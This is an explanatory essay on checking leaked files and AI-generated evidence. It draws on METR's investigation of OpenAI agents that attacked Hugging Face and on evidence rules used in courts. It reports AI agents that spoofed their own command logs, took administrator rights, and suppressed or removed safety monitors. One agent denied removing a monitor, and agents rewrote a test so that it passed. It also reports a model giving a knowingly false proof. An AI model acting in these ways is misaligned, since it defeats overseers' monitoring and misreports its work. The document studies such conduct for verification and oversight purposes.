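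Reproducing a model's answer doesn't prove much, because a forger can rerun the model too. They can repeat the question until the model gives the answer they want, or steer it with instructions that they leave out of the screenshot. Anthropic describes a technique called prefill, in which the user writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. A transcript made this way can attribute the user's own words to the model.

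The output of an open model, whose files anyone can download, can sometimes be reproduced exactly. Whoever claims that the model produced a text publishes the complete input, the model version and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. Others can then run the model and should get the same words, although small differences between computers can change one word and so everything after it. A match shows that the model produces this text from this input, but not that any agent in actual use ever received that input.

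Outside investigators cannot rerun a model if its developer withholds access. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it afterwards. METR could not query the model, so the investigation depended on the logs.

### Who holds the logs

OpenAI held the transcripts of its agents' actions and reasoning, as well as the only full copy of their message board. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices in late July and August 2026. They took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They could ask for data but not search the company's systems themselves.

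OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check this selection, the investigators took 15 random messages about the attack from the message board and could find the author of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for the board's address.

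The investigators tested the new set the same way. They took 100 random messages and found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a probable author for six more. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages on the main board. But some transcripts had gaps, so the data captured only a little over 90% of the activity there.

Comparing two records of the same events is an unusually good test of completeness, but few leaks have a second record to compare. OpenAI held both records here, so the match doesn't rule out that it doctored both. METR noticed no sign of redaction in the transcripts. It also found that they showed agents losing access to Hugging Face on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it cut them off. Hugging Face's private server records would be an even better comparison, because nobody at OpenAI could have copied details from them.

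The agents had also tampered with the logs. They wrongly believed that the program scoring their exercise would check their transcripts for cheating. Some replaced part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer carried out another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All were small and obvious, but larger ones would have been harder to notice.

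The message board has a similar weakness. Agents had gained administrator rights on the computers that ran it by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had edited the board in any way that mattered, but could not rule it out. A log is more reliable if the system sends each entry at once to a machine the agent can't reach, and an independent service timestamps each entry's hash.

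The investigators found the false commands only on their third visit, after an earlier automated search for deception had missed them. If OpenAI had stopped after the two days it first planned, the published account would have overstated the transcripts' reliability.

They also had to rely on AI to read the material, since a single transcript could run to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the attacking agents. METR did not catch the model lying, but doubts it would have noticed a lie. METR also found the model too charitable. When one agent submitted malicious code under a harmless description, the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Another company's model might have made different mistakes, but using one would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

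OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, though it stands by its findings. The public can't read the transcripts and has to rely on METR's account of them.

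Access to logs can change the explanation of an incident. In a 3 August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 state attorneys general relied on public reporting to say that the intrusion was meant to steal an answer key. METR used AI tools to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The tools classified about 60 as mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely, but outsiders could not have made them without the transcripts.

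The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had apparently left for future versions of itself, and warned of court penalties if it did not. Alabama issued a subpoena three weeks later, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

When a customer runs the agent, the customer has a record as well as the developer. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, tells customers to keep the request and response numbers, tool calls and application records if the company's monitor stops a task. Someone checking a leaked transcript of that task could then compare it with two copies, one at OpenAI and one at the customer, much as investigators compared the altered report with David Satter's original. This doesn't help with agents that OpenAI runs for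 itself.

### An agent's account of its own actions

When a log is in doubt, the AI system's own account of what happened also needs supporting evidence, as two cases at OpenAI in October 2026 show. In the first, which ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) dates to 3 October, a researcher had asked an agent to search old messages in the chat program Slack without posting anything there. When a safety monitor stalled, the agent treated the instruction not to post as a reason to suppress the monitor's alerts to the security team. It told the researcher only that no messages had been sent, which was true but left out the suppressed alerts, the fact the researcher most needed to know.

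*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) gives more detail on the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October. A user asked an agent to copy part of a reference program. The agent had already been told by another agent never to disable the monitor, but it handed the work to a subagent with a looser instruction to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference. The monitor disappeared. When the user asked the agent directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

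The agents had also replaced the automated test that checked for a monitor with one that passed only if the monitor was missing. Anyone who ran the new test would have seen it pass and might have taken that as support for the denial. Comparing the code before and after would have exposed both changes without requiring anyone to judge the agent's honesty.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It plans to restart agents many times from the same point to measure how often they disable the monitor, but this can't show why it happened in the original run.

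It is still worth asking an agent what it did. In a separate experiment by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training process and let the run appear successful, but admitted what it had done when asked directly. To use invented figures, if agents that removed a monitor admit it half the time and innocent agents wrongly confess 1% of the time, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 50, while a denial only cuts them roughly in half. Investigators can therefore use a confession to decide where to look, but should keep looking after a denial.

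### Proofs and events

Some output needs no log and no trust in its source. In a training example in the Claude Opus 4 system card, a user asked for a proof that, for all real numbers *x*, *y* and *z*,

6(*xy* + *yz* + *zx*) ≤ (*x* + *y* + *z*)(*x* + *y* + *z* + √(3(*x*² + *y*² + *z*²)))

The model worked out that the statement is false when all three numbers are −1, because the left side is then 18 and the right side is 0. It still replied with a plausible-looking proof and did not mention the problem. Its private reasoning would have revealed the problem, but anyone can find it without that reasoning by substituting −1 for each number.

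The user had asked for the proof in Lean, a programming language with a checker that tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The checker rejects any proof of a false statement, however convincing it looks, so a theorem is proved if its proof passes, whether a mathematician, a fraudster or an AI system wrote it.

Readers still have to confirm that the formal statement means what its presenter claims. They should also look for the command "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof and which Claude Opus 4 considered using. They should run the checker themselves, since a message that a proof has passed is just another claim.

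Anyone can check parts of a leak without trusting the person who supplied it, for example by recomputing a file's hash or verifying an email's signature. But these checks establish facts about files, and a whistleblower's accusation is usually about an event. Claude Opus 4's email to the FDA said that the drug company would report 87 serious adverse events instead of 142, or 3.1% of patients instead of 5.0%. These figures are consistent, since both percentages fit a trial of about 2,800 people, but Anthropic had made up the trial. To find out whether any patients had been harmed, the FDA would have had to contact the hospitals that supposedly treated them.

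## Institutions that could judge a contested release

The possible checks depend on who is checking. A health regulator, for example, can order a hospital to hand over its records, while a reporter can only ask for them. Courts have the strongest powers, but they use them only when somebody brings a case, and their basic test for a document is easier to pass than most people would expect.

### What a court requires of a document

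A US court can order a company to produce an original file and its supposed author to testify under oath, powers that the reporters who checked the Panama Papers did not have.

Under Rule 901, a party that wants to use a document needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. A witness who recognises the document is normally enough, and Rule 902 requires no witness for some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records. A judge who thinks a memo has only a 30% chance of being genuine might still have to admit it, because a reasonable jury could disagree. The jury then decides whether it is authentic. A news report that a court "accepted" a leaked memo may therefore mean only that a witness recognised it.

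*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a stricter test that US judges and lawyers have drafted for deepfakes. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the item will ordinarily not be enough to do this, because a good fake could have fooled the witness.

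The draft would stop a company from forcing an inquiry just by saying "deepfake". Judges can already limit vaguer attacks on evidence. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in that case.

The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, which leaves an odd gap. A company that produces an original invoice with a different total has shown that someone altered the leaked copy, but not that AI did it. Konrad Kujau's handwritten Hitler diaries would have to pass only the old, easier test. The committee wants advice on whether to cover all AI, but that change would still exclude forgeries made by hand.

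The committee has not proposed adopting the draft. In a survey of federal judges, only 15 reported having dealt with deepfake issues, about 1.6% of the 931 surveyed according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). This is good evidence that disputes over deepfakes are rare, but the count would miss forgeries that nobody challenged. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has argued since 2020 that courts already have the tools they need, including in a talk summarised by Starling Lab (2026).

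### When the evidence is an AI system's conclusion

The same committee has also worked on the separate problem of evidence that everyone agrees came from an AI system. Under Rule 702, an expert witness must show that an opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) explains that a party could avoid this requirement by submitting a program's output without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standard to that output.

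If an AI agent leaked emails with a report concluding that managers hid a chemical spill, the emails would have to pass Rule 901, but the conclusion is the kind of evidence Rule 707 is meant for. Under the committee's latest version of Rule 707, the party relying on the conclusion would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce the result. It makes sense to ask the same questions outside court, especially since nobody can cross-examine the agent.

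Furman reports that public comments on the proposal were mixed. Some critics saw no problem yet to solve, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but held it back to consult technologists. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years, so federal judges must rely on the existing rules for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project.

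### Fabricated witnesses in a California housing case

State judges have their own rules, and one has already dealt with AI-made evidence in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the plaintiffs represented themselves. In March 2025 they asked for judgment without a trial. Their exhibits included videos, photographs and screenshots of messages presented as testimony or admissions, according to DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom*.

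eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) lists nine exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected AI had created or altered. Two were videos of a supposed witness, Geri Haas, in which her face showed no expression and the picture looped. The judge could compare them with another exhibit that seemed to show Haas in real life. According to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, the judge's suspicion grew at a hearing in June, when one of the plaintiffs said that some people in the suspect exhibits had died or that she could not contact them.

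The judge ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end the case. On 9 September she dismissed it and barred them from filing it again, and in early November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

The case supports Pfefferkorn's view that existing powers can work, but the videos were crude. Better software would fix the looping and the blank face, but the judge's questions about the witnesses would remain useful because the software would not supply a living witness who could answer questions in court.

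This kind of penalty works on people with a lawsuit to lose, and an anonymous leaker has none. A court also rules only on the exhibits that matter to the dispute before it, so a verdict might settle whether ten files in a mass release are authentic and leave the rest unexamined.

### What a whistleblower office could do

Some regulators run offices that reward and protect people who report wrongdoing, and these offices can act without waiting for a lawsuit. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, propose one for the AI industry. It would receive and investigate tips, much as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) does in finance. The SEC's whistleblower programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023.

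The proposal draws on the cases of 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of them suffered retaliation. Beri and Baker therefore recommend legal protection and anonymous reporting. They also recommend adequate staff, advice for people unsure whether to report, and rewards of perhaps 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty.

They studied how an office can attract tips, not how it should check them. Their sample contains only successful tips, so it cannot show how many false ones an office would receive. A share of a large fine would be a strong incentive to forge evidence. A forger would have to fool the office's investigators to collect that share, but thousands of people could use AI to try, and each attempt would take up staff time.

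The proposal also assumes human whistleblowers, and much of it would not transfer to AI systems. An AI agent has no career to protect and no use for a reward. At least 90% of the whistleblowers in the sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas an agent may have read only one folder. According to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. An office that receives a tip from an agent should treat it as a lead and ask whoever runs the agent for the original files and logs.

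A specialised office has limited jurisdiction. An AI regulator might investigate why an agent at a chemical company leaked files, but it would probably have no authority over the company's pollution, which would be a matter for the environmental regulator. Such offices also tend to keep their investigations confidential, which protects sources but leaves the public waiting for the findings.

### Shared checking for newsrooms

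Newsrooms can start work within an hour and publish what they find. But Schellmann and colleagues point out that mostly only the largest and best-funded can afford specialist staff and tools for verification. They suggest shared verification services, like the wire services through which newspapers once pooled their reporting. The models they cite for this include the Global Investigative Journalism Network and Bellingcat, a group known for investigating with publicly available evidence.

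A shared service could employ a PDF examiner and keep a chemist on call, which few local papers could do alone. It could also test detection tools as new generators appear, so each reporter would not have to. But it could not compel anyone to hand over a document.

Sharing findings also spreads any mistakes in them, so for the most serious accusations a second team should work separately and see the first team's conclusions only after reaching its own.

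### An invented case: copying the files and tracing the agent's access

Suppose a chemical company uses an AI agent to prepare its environmental reports. The agent publishes 400,000 of the company's files on a public website, with a summary that makes four accusations: for three years, a plant discharged more solvent into a river than its permit allowed; managers lowered the test results before sending them to the regulator; the chief executive approved this; and the company paid a government inspector to stay away.

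The checkers should copy the files before they start reading. Ideally, three organisations in different countries each download everything, hash every file and have an independent service timestamp the hashes. If the hashes match, nobody can later change a file unnoticed. If a file's hashes differ, someone may have replaced it during the downloads, and the checkers should examine it first. The copying should happen in the first few hours, because the website's owner can take the collection down, perhaps because the company has obtained a court order. The checkers should not repost everything, because the files may contain employees' medical records.

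Next, the checkers need to know what the agent could access. The company's permission records should list the folders it could open and whether it could change the files in them. Suppose these records account for 390,000 of the files, but the other 10,000, including an email from the chief executive, come from places the agent had no permission to read. The agent may have broken in, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, or someone may have given it the files or invented them. The checkers should trust those 10,000 files less until they find out which.

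If the agent could only read the folder of laboratory reports, it could not have altered the originals. It could still have altered the copies it published, so the checkers would want to compare the hashes of those copies with the hashes of the company's originals. The folder listing would also help them check whether the release is complete. If the permitted folders held 410,000 files and the agent published 390,000, some of the 20,000 it left out might contain innocent explanations for the accusations.

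The company holds all these records and may refuse to share them, or edit them before sharing them. If it rents its computers from a cloud provider, that provider may have its own access logs, which a court could order it to produce.

### The 75 files behind the accusations

Suppose the four accusations rest on 75 files: 36 monthly laboratory reports, the 36 versions sent to the regulator, two invoices and the chief executive's email. The checkers should search the release themselves as well as use the agent's summary, because an agent that misunderstood the files would probably cite the ones that fit its mistake. They should look especially for innocent explanations. A notice that the laboratory's instrument had been reading too high would weaken the accusation of altered results even if every file was genuine. Nobody can easily block this step once the files are public, but a team without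 a chemist could fail to see why the notice matters.

The river accusation would still hold if a few laboratory reports were wrong. The accusation against the chief executive is much more fragile, because it requires three things to be true. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the email is real. If it is, there is a 90% chance that the chief executive wrote it and not an assistant. If so, there is a 70% chance that "the usual adjustment" means lowering the results. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50%, although each seemed likely.

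The checkers then look for outside copies. The regulator has the 36 reports the company submitted, but if it publishes them online, a match proves little. The independent laboratory that tested the water has better evidence, because its records are unpublished. Suppose it finds records for 30 of the 36 months, and 29 match the leaked laboratory reports exactly. Those 29 reports show more solvent than the permit allowed, while the reports sent to the regulator show less. This is strong evidence of the discharges and the altered figures, and it doesn't depend on trusting the agent. The laboratory may have reissued a corrected report for the other month, but the checkers should not rely on that month until they know why it differs.

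If the laboratory's records matched the lower figures instead, the first two accusations would probably collapse, and the leaked reports would look like forgeries.

The laboratory may refuse to help because the company is its customer. The bank will probably not confirm a payment to the inspector without a court order. The regulator can demand the laboratory's records, but it may be reluctant to reveal that it accepted false reports for three years.

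### Signatures, logs and the company's reply

Some of the leaked emails may have valid DKIM signatures, but their value as evidence depends on which server signed them. The laboratory's server signed the emails that delivered its results, and the agent could not have forged those signatures without the laboratory's key. A signature from the chemical company's server is weaker evidence, because the agent worked inside the company and may have been able to send mail through that server. If a signed email had a different attachment from the one in the leak, that would count heavily against the leaked version. The chief executive's email is internal and has no signature, so this check doesn't change the probability that it is authentic. If the agent published its emails as PDFs, the published copies lost their signatures, but the recipients may have kept signed copies.

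The agent's logs could resolve more. The checkers should ask both the chemical company and the AI developer for them and compare the two sets. Evidence in the logs that the agent copied a laboratory report unchanged would raise confidence in that report, while evidence that it wrote the chief executive's email would discredit the main evidence against the chief executive.

Suppose the logs show that the agent found a line in the accounts labelled "consulting, March", assumed it was a bribe and made the two invoices itself, guessing at what the missing paperwork would look like. The invoices would be fabrications even if the agent never meant to deceive anyone, but the line in the accounts might still be worth investigating.

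The logs may also show that a person told the agent to publish the files. If that person worked for a competitor, the checkers should look harder for planted documents, but the laboratory's records would be no less reliable. Either company could refuse to release the logs or let a routine deletion policy erase them. METR had to negotiate access to OpenAI's transcripts, whereas a court could order both companies to preserve and produce the logs.

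The checkers should now ask the company about specific files. They might ask whether the chief executive sent this email at 9:14 on 3 March and, if not, what the mail server holds for that time. If the company produces a different original and the recipient's copy matches it, the leaked version is probably forged. If the company confirms the email but says that "the usual adjustment" meant a correction for temperature, the email is almost certainly authentic and only its meaning is in dispute. A general statement that the leak "contains fabrications" should barely change the checkers' assessment.

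It is better to obtain the laboratory's records before writing to the company, because the company could otherwise ask the laboratory not to cooperate. The company can refuse to answer or ask a court to stop publication. Its silence would be weak evidence either way, since lawyers often advise even innocent clients to say nothing.

### A separate grade for each claim

A single verdict on the 400,000 files would mislead people, because some accusations are now much better supported than others. Assuming the company has confirmed that the chief executive's email is genuine, the checkers could publish something like this.

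| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The plant exceeded its permit | 29 monthly reports match the laboratory's own records | Established for those 29 months |
| Someone lowered the results | The laboratory's figures differ from those the regulator received | Established |
| Managers did it deliberately | Managers sent the lower figures, but the company says they were corrections | Probable |
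| The chief executive approved it | One genuine email with a disputed meaning | Unresolved |
| The company bribed an inspector | Two invoices that the agent made, and a vague line in the accounts | Unsupported |
| The release is complete | 20,000 files missing from the permitted folders | False |

The agent's summary combined the second and third claims into a single accusation. They need separate grades because the laboratory's records can show that the figures changed, but not who changed them or why. The bribery claim should be graded unsupported rather than false, because the bank's records could still confirm it.

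The checkers should explain each grade by saying which files they examined, what they compared them with, who refused to help, and what evidence would change the result. Journalists told Schellmann and colleagues that a detector's 70% confidence rating was of little use to them, and that they preferred a clear yes or no. Their complaint is fair when nobody can explain where the 70% came from. But forcing a yes or no on the claim about the chief executive would hide the most important fact, that the email is real but its meaning is uncertain. A short written explanation would help readers more than a percentage or a yes or no.

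### How sure to be before acting

Residents who drink from the river can't wait for every claim to be established. Whether to act depends on the probability that a claim is true and on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let *p* be that probability, *W* the harm of acting if the claim is false, and *D* the harm of waiting if it is true. Acting is better when *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means

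*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

Suppose giving out bottled water for a week would do 1 unit of harm, through cost and alarm, if the accusation was false, while letting people drink polluted water for that week would do 19. The authorities should then give out bottled water if the chance of pollution is above 5%. Wrongly closing the plant might do as much harm as wrongly leaving it open, which gives a threshold of 50%, the "more likely than not" standard that US civil courts generally use. If prosecuting an innocent chief executive is 19 times as bad as delaying a justified prosecution, the threshold for prosecuting is 95%.

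The harm of waiting depends on how long the wait will be. If the laboratory has promised its records by tomorrow, *D* is the harm from drinking the water for one more day rather than a week. A decision that would otherwise be urgent might then reasonably wait a day. Actions that are hard to undo, such as naming someone as a criminal, should also have a higher threshold than their immediate harm alone would justify, because later evidence can't fully repair the damage.

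Forgers can exploit a low threshold for warnings. If a 5% chance of poisoned water is enough to trigger a warning, anyone who can make such a story slightly plausible can alarm one town after another, and people will eventually ignore the warnings. The authorities can reduce this problem by testing the river, which is cheap and gives a result that does not depend on whether any document is authentic. A clean sample would make the bottled water unnecessary, though it would not clear the company of discharges that had already stopped.

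Whoever checks the files should therefore publish the grade separately from any advice about what to do. "There is a 10% chance that the water is unsafe, so drink bottled water until Friday" is a reasonable message. Officials who say the water is polluted so that people take the warning seriously will lose credibility if it turns out to be clean. People may also agree about the evidence but disagree about the harms. A resident with small children and an employee at the plant could both accept the 10% and want different things done.

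### When people distrust the checkers

All of this assumes that people believe whoever publishes the grades. Schellmann and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that trust in traditional news media is falling, particularly among US conservatives. They argue that people have shifted their trust to others, such as independent creators, rather than stopped trusting altogether.

A verdict is weaker evidence to a reader who distrusts the body that issued it. Suppose one reader thinks a checking body would approve 90% of genuine files and 5% of forgeries. For that reader, the body's approval multiplies the odds that a file is genuine by 18. A second reader agrees about the genuine files but thinks the body is biased against chemical companies and would approve 60% of forgeries that made such a company look bad. For the second reader, approval of a file like that multiplies the odds by only 1.5. The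 second reader may be wrong about the body, but given that belief, it is reasonable to give the verdict little weight.

The body could give that reader evidence about its error rate. An outsider could mix 20 forged files into a set of genuine ones and ask the body to sort them, without telling it how many were forged. If it approved none of the forgeries, its true rate of approving forgeries like these would probably be below 14%, far less than 60%. The forgeries would have to be good, and someone the sceptics trust should make them.

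The company could also appoint its own examiner to work beside the checkers. Both sides would agree in advance on which records to compare and what would count as a match. If the company's examiner confirmed that 29 laboratory reports matched, readers who distrusted the checkers would have a much better reason to believe it. The examiner should be free to publish a dissent. The company might refuse because it expected to lose, or because it feared that taking part would make a biased process look fair.

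A distrusted body can still be convincing when its finding goes against its own interests. In the chemical case, one accusation concerns a government inspector, so the regulator's assurance that no bribery took place would be weak evidence. The regulator would be much more believable if it admitted accepting three years of false figures, because that admission would damage its own reputation.

Publishing the grounds is especially important when trust is low. The Justice Department called the letter to Larry Nassar a fake without publishing a full analysis, so people who distrusted the department could judge only some of its reasons. In the chemical case, sceptics can recompute the hashes, and the laboratory can publish its 30 records for anyone to compare with the leak. But sceptics can't repeat a check of confidential bank records. If a court orders the bank to show those records to an examiner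 in private, the public still has to trust the examiner's account.
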